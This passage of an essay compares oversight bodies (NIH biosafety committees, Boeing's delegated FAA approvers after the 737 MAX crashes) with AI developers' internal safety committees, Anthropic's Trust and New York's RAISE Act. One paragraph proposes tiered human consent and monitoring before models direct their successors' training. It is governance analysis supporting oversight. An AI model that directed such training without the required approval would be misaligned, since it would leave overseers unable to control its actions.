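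Each institution sets up a biosafety committee. Under the 2024 edition of the guidelines, it needs at least five members who together have the expertise to judge the work. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Members may not review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions.

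The guidelines sort experiments by danger. Scientists may need approval from both the committee and the NIH director to make a disease-causing microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Most work on more dangerous microbes needs the committee's approval before it starts. Scientists notify the committee when they begin lower-risk experiments, and many routine experiments are exempt.

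AI developers could sort automated research in a similar way. They could require consent before a model directs its successor's main training runs, require notice of mid-sized projects, and leave small experiments to the monitors. Sorting would be harder than in biology, where researchers can look up a microbe's risk group, because the danger of an AI experiment depends on a model whose abilities the developer may not fully know.

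NIH can suspend or end funding to an institution that breaks the guidelines, or require NIH's prior approval for every project there. One laboratory that ignores its university's committee can therefore endanger everyone's grants, which gives the university's leaders a reason to protect the committee.

The committees have still failed in several ways. In the early 2000s the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, asked hundreds of them for their minutes and found that many kept poor records or seldom met. The group also exposed the best-known case, in which a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning a laboratory chamber in 2006. The university did not report the infection to the federal government until the following year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which regulates the most dangerous microbes under a separate programme,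 then stopped the university's work on them, and the university paid a $1 million fine. The work stopped because a regulator had the power to stop it, but the regulator could act only after outsiders had found out about the infection.

In 2022, Boston University and the NIH institute that had funded one of its laboratories disagreed over whether an experiment needed federal review. Scientists at the laboratory had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an earlier strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university's committee and the city's public health commission had both approved the work, but institute officials learned of it from press reports and said the scientists should have consulted them.

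The institution also appoints every member, including the outsiders, and some hospitals and companies pay a commercial firm to supply the committee. An outsider from the neighbourhood may not know enough to challenge a leading virologist. NIH has tried to compensate by requiring institutions, since June 2025, to post the minutes of their committee meetings online. Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's Trust publishes minutes.

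### Boeing's engineers

Boeing employees help certify Boeing aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised manufacturers' engineers to check designs on its behalf, and its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the work itself.

The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to its staff. From 2009, Boeing selected them and its managers supervised them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system.

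Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight control system called MCAS, acting on a faulty reading from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. FAA engineers did not fully understand how much stronger Boeing had made MCAS during development.

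A September 2020 report by the staff of the House transportation committee described the pressure on Boeing's approvers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had money at stake in the approvers' decisions, because it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This gave managers a reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

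In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. The House staff found that several of Boeing's approvers knew about this result and that none told the FAA. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported signs of undue pressure on the approvers and said the FAA office overseeing them had too few experienced engineers.

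A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was sound and that the agency should improve it rather than abandon it. That is plausible, since manufacturers' engineers had checked aircraft for decades while flying became much safer.

In November 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and Boeing regained part of it only in September 2025. In August 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million over alleged pressure on approvers at Boeing's South Carolina plant. That December Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve Boeing's choice of approvers, protected the approvers' right to talk to FAA staff, and penalised managers who interfered with them. But an expert panel found in February 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against approvers, particularly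 through pay and the order of layoffs.

### What the AI bodies have and lack

Boeing's approvers had strong outside backing. The law forbade selling a new type of aircraft without certification, and the FAA could take back the authority it had delegated. That backing was not enough, because the approvers depended on managers for their careers and the regulator did not know what to ask. Biosafety committees usually face weaker commercial pressure, but they too fail when scientists do not tell them what has happened.

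| Approver | Duty to seek its approval | Outside members | Authority that can withdraw its role | Protection from managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosafety committees | Yes, for listed experiments | At least two | NIH, by requiring its own approval | Partial, since the institution appoints members |
| Boeing's approvers before 2020 | Yes, by law | None | FAA | Weak |
| OpenAI's safety committee | None published for internal work | All known members | None | Fairly strong, though Altman sits on the parent board |
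| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Yes, for "relevant" decisions | None | None | None published |
| Anthropic's Trust | Only for Risk Reports that rely heavily on rivals' risks | All | None | Strong, except against founders and staff acting together |

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust are more independent of managers than Boeing's approvers were. The responsible scaling officer is in much the same position as Boeing's approvers, except that a co-founder in the post would be harder to punish and would own far more of the company.

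According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a separate agreement made when the Trust began also let the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, a right that many biosafety committees lack. Anthropic could refuse only on certain grounds, such as customer confidentiality or clearly unreasonable expense. If that agreement survived the listing, the trustees could ask for advisers as well as documents, though they would have to know that a project existed before they could ask about it.

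Governments cannot withdraw the authority of AI developers' internal committees and trusts, because they did not delegate it. The FAA could take back certification work from Boeing because Boeing needed a certificate, and NIH can demand to approve projects itself because universities want its money. An AI developer needs no permission to train a model or use it in-house. If regulators lost confidence in OpenAI's committee, they could sue or try to embarrass the company but could not make the decision in the committee's place. To change that, lawmakers would have to require approval for certain experiments and give an agency enough expert staff to take over when an internal approver failed.

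New York may be able to take a smaller step without a new statute. Its financial services department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to appoint a chief information security officer who reports in writing to the board at least once a year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the RAISE Act gives the department broad rulemaking power. If that power covers internal governance, the department could require large developers to name the person or body that approves extensive internal use, and to report whenever managers go ahead without that approval.
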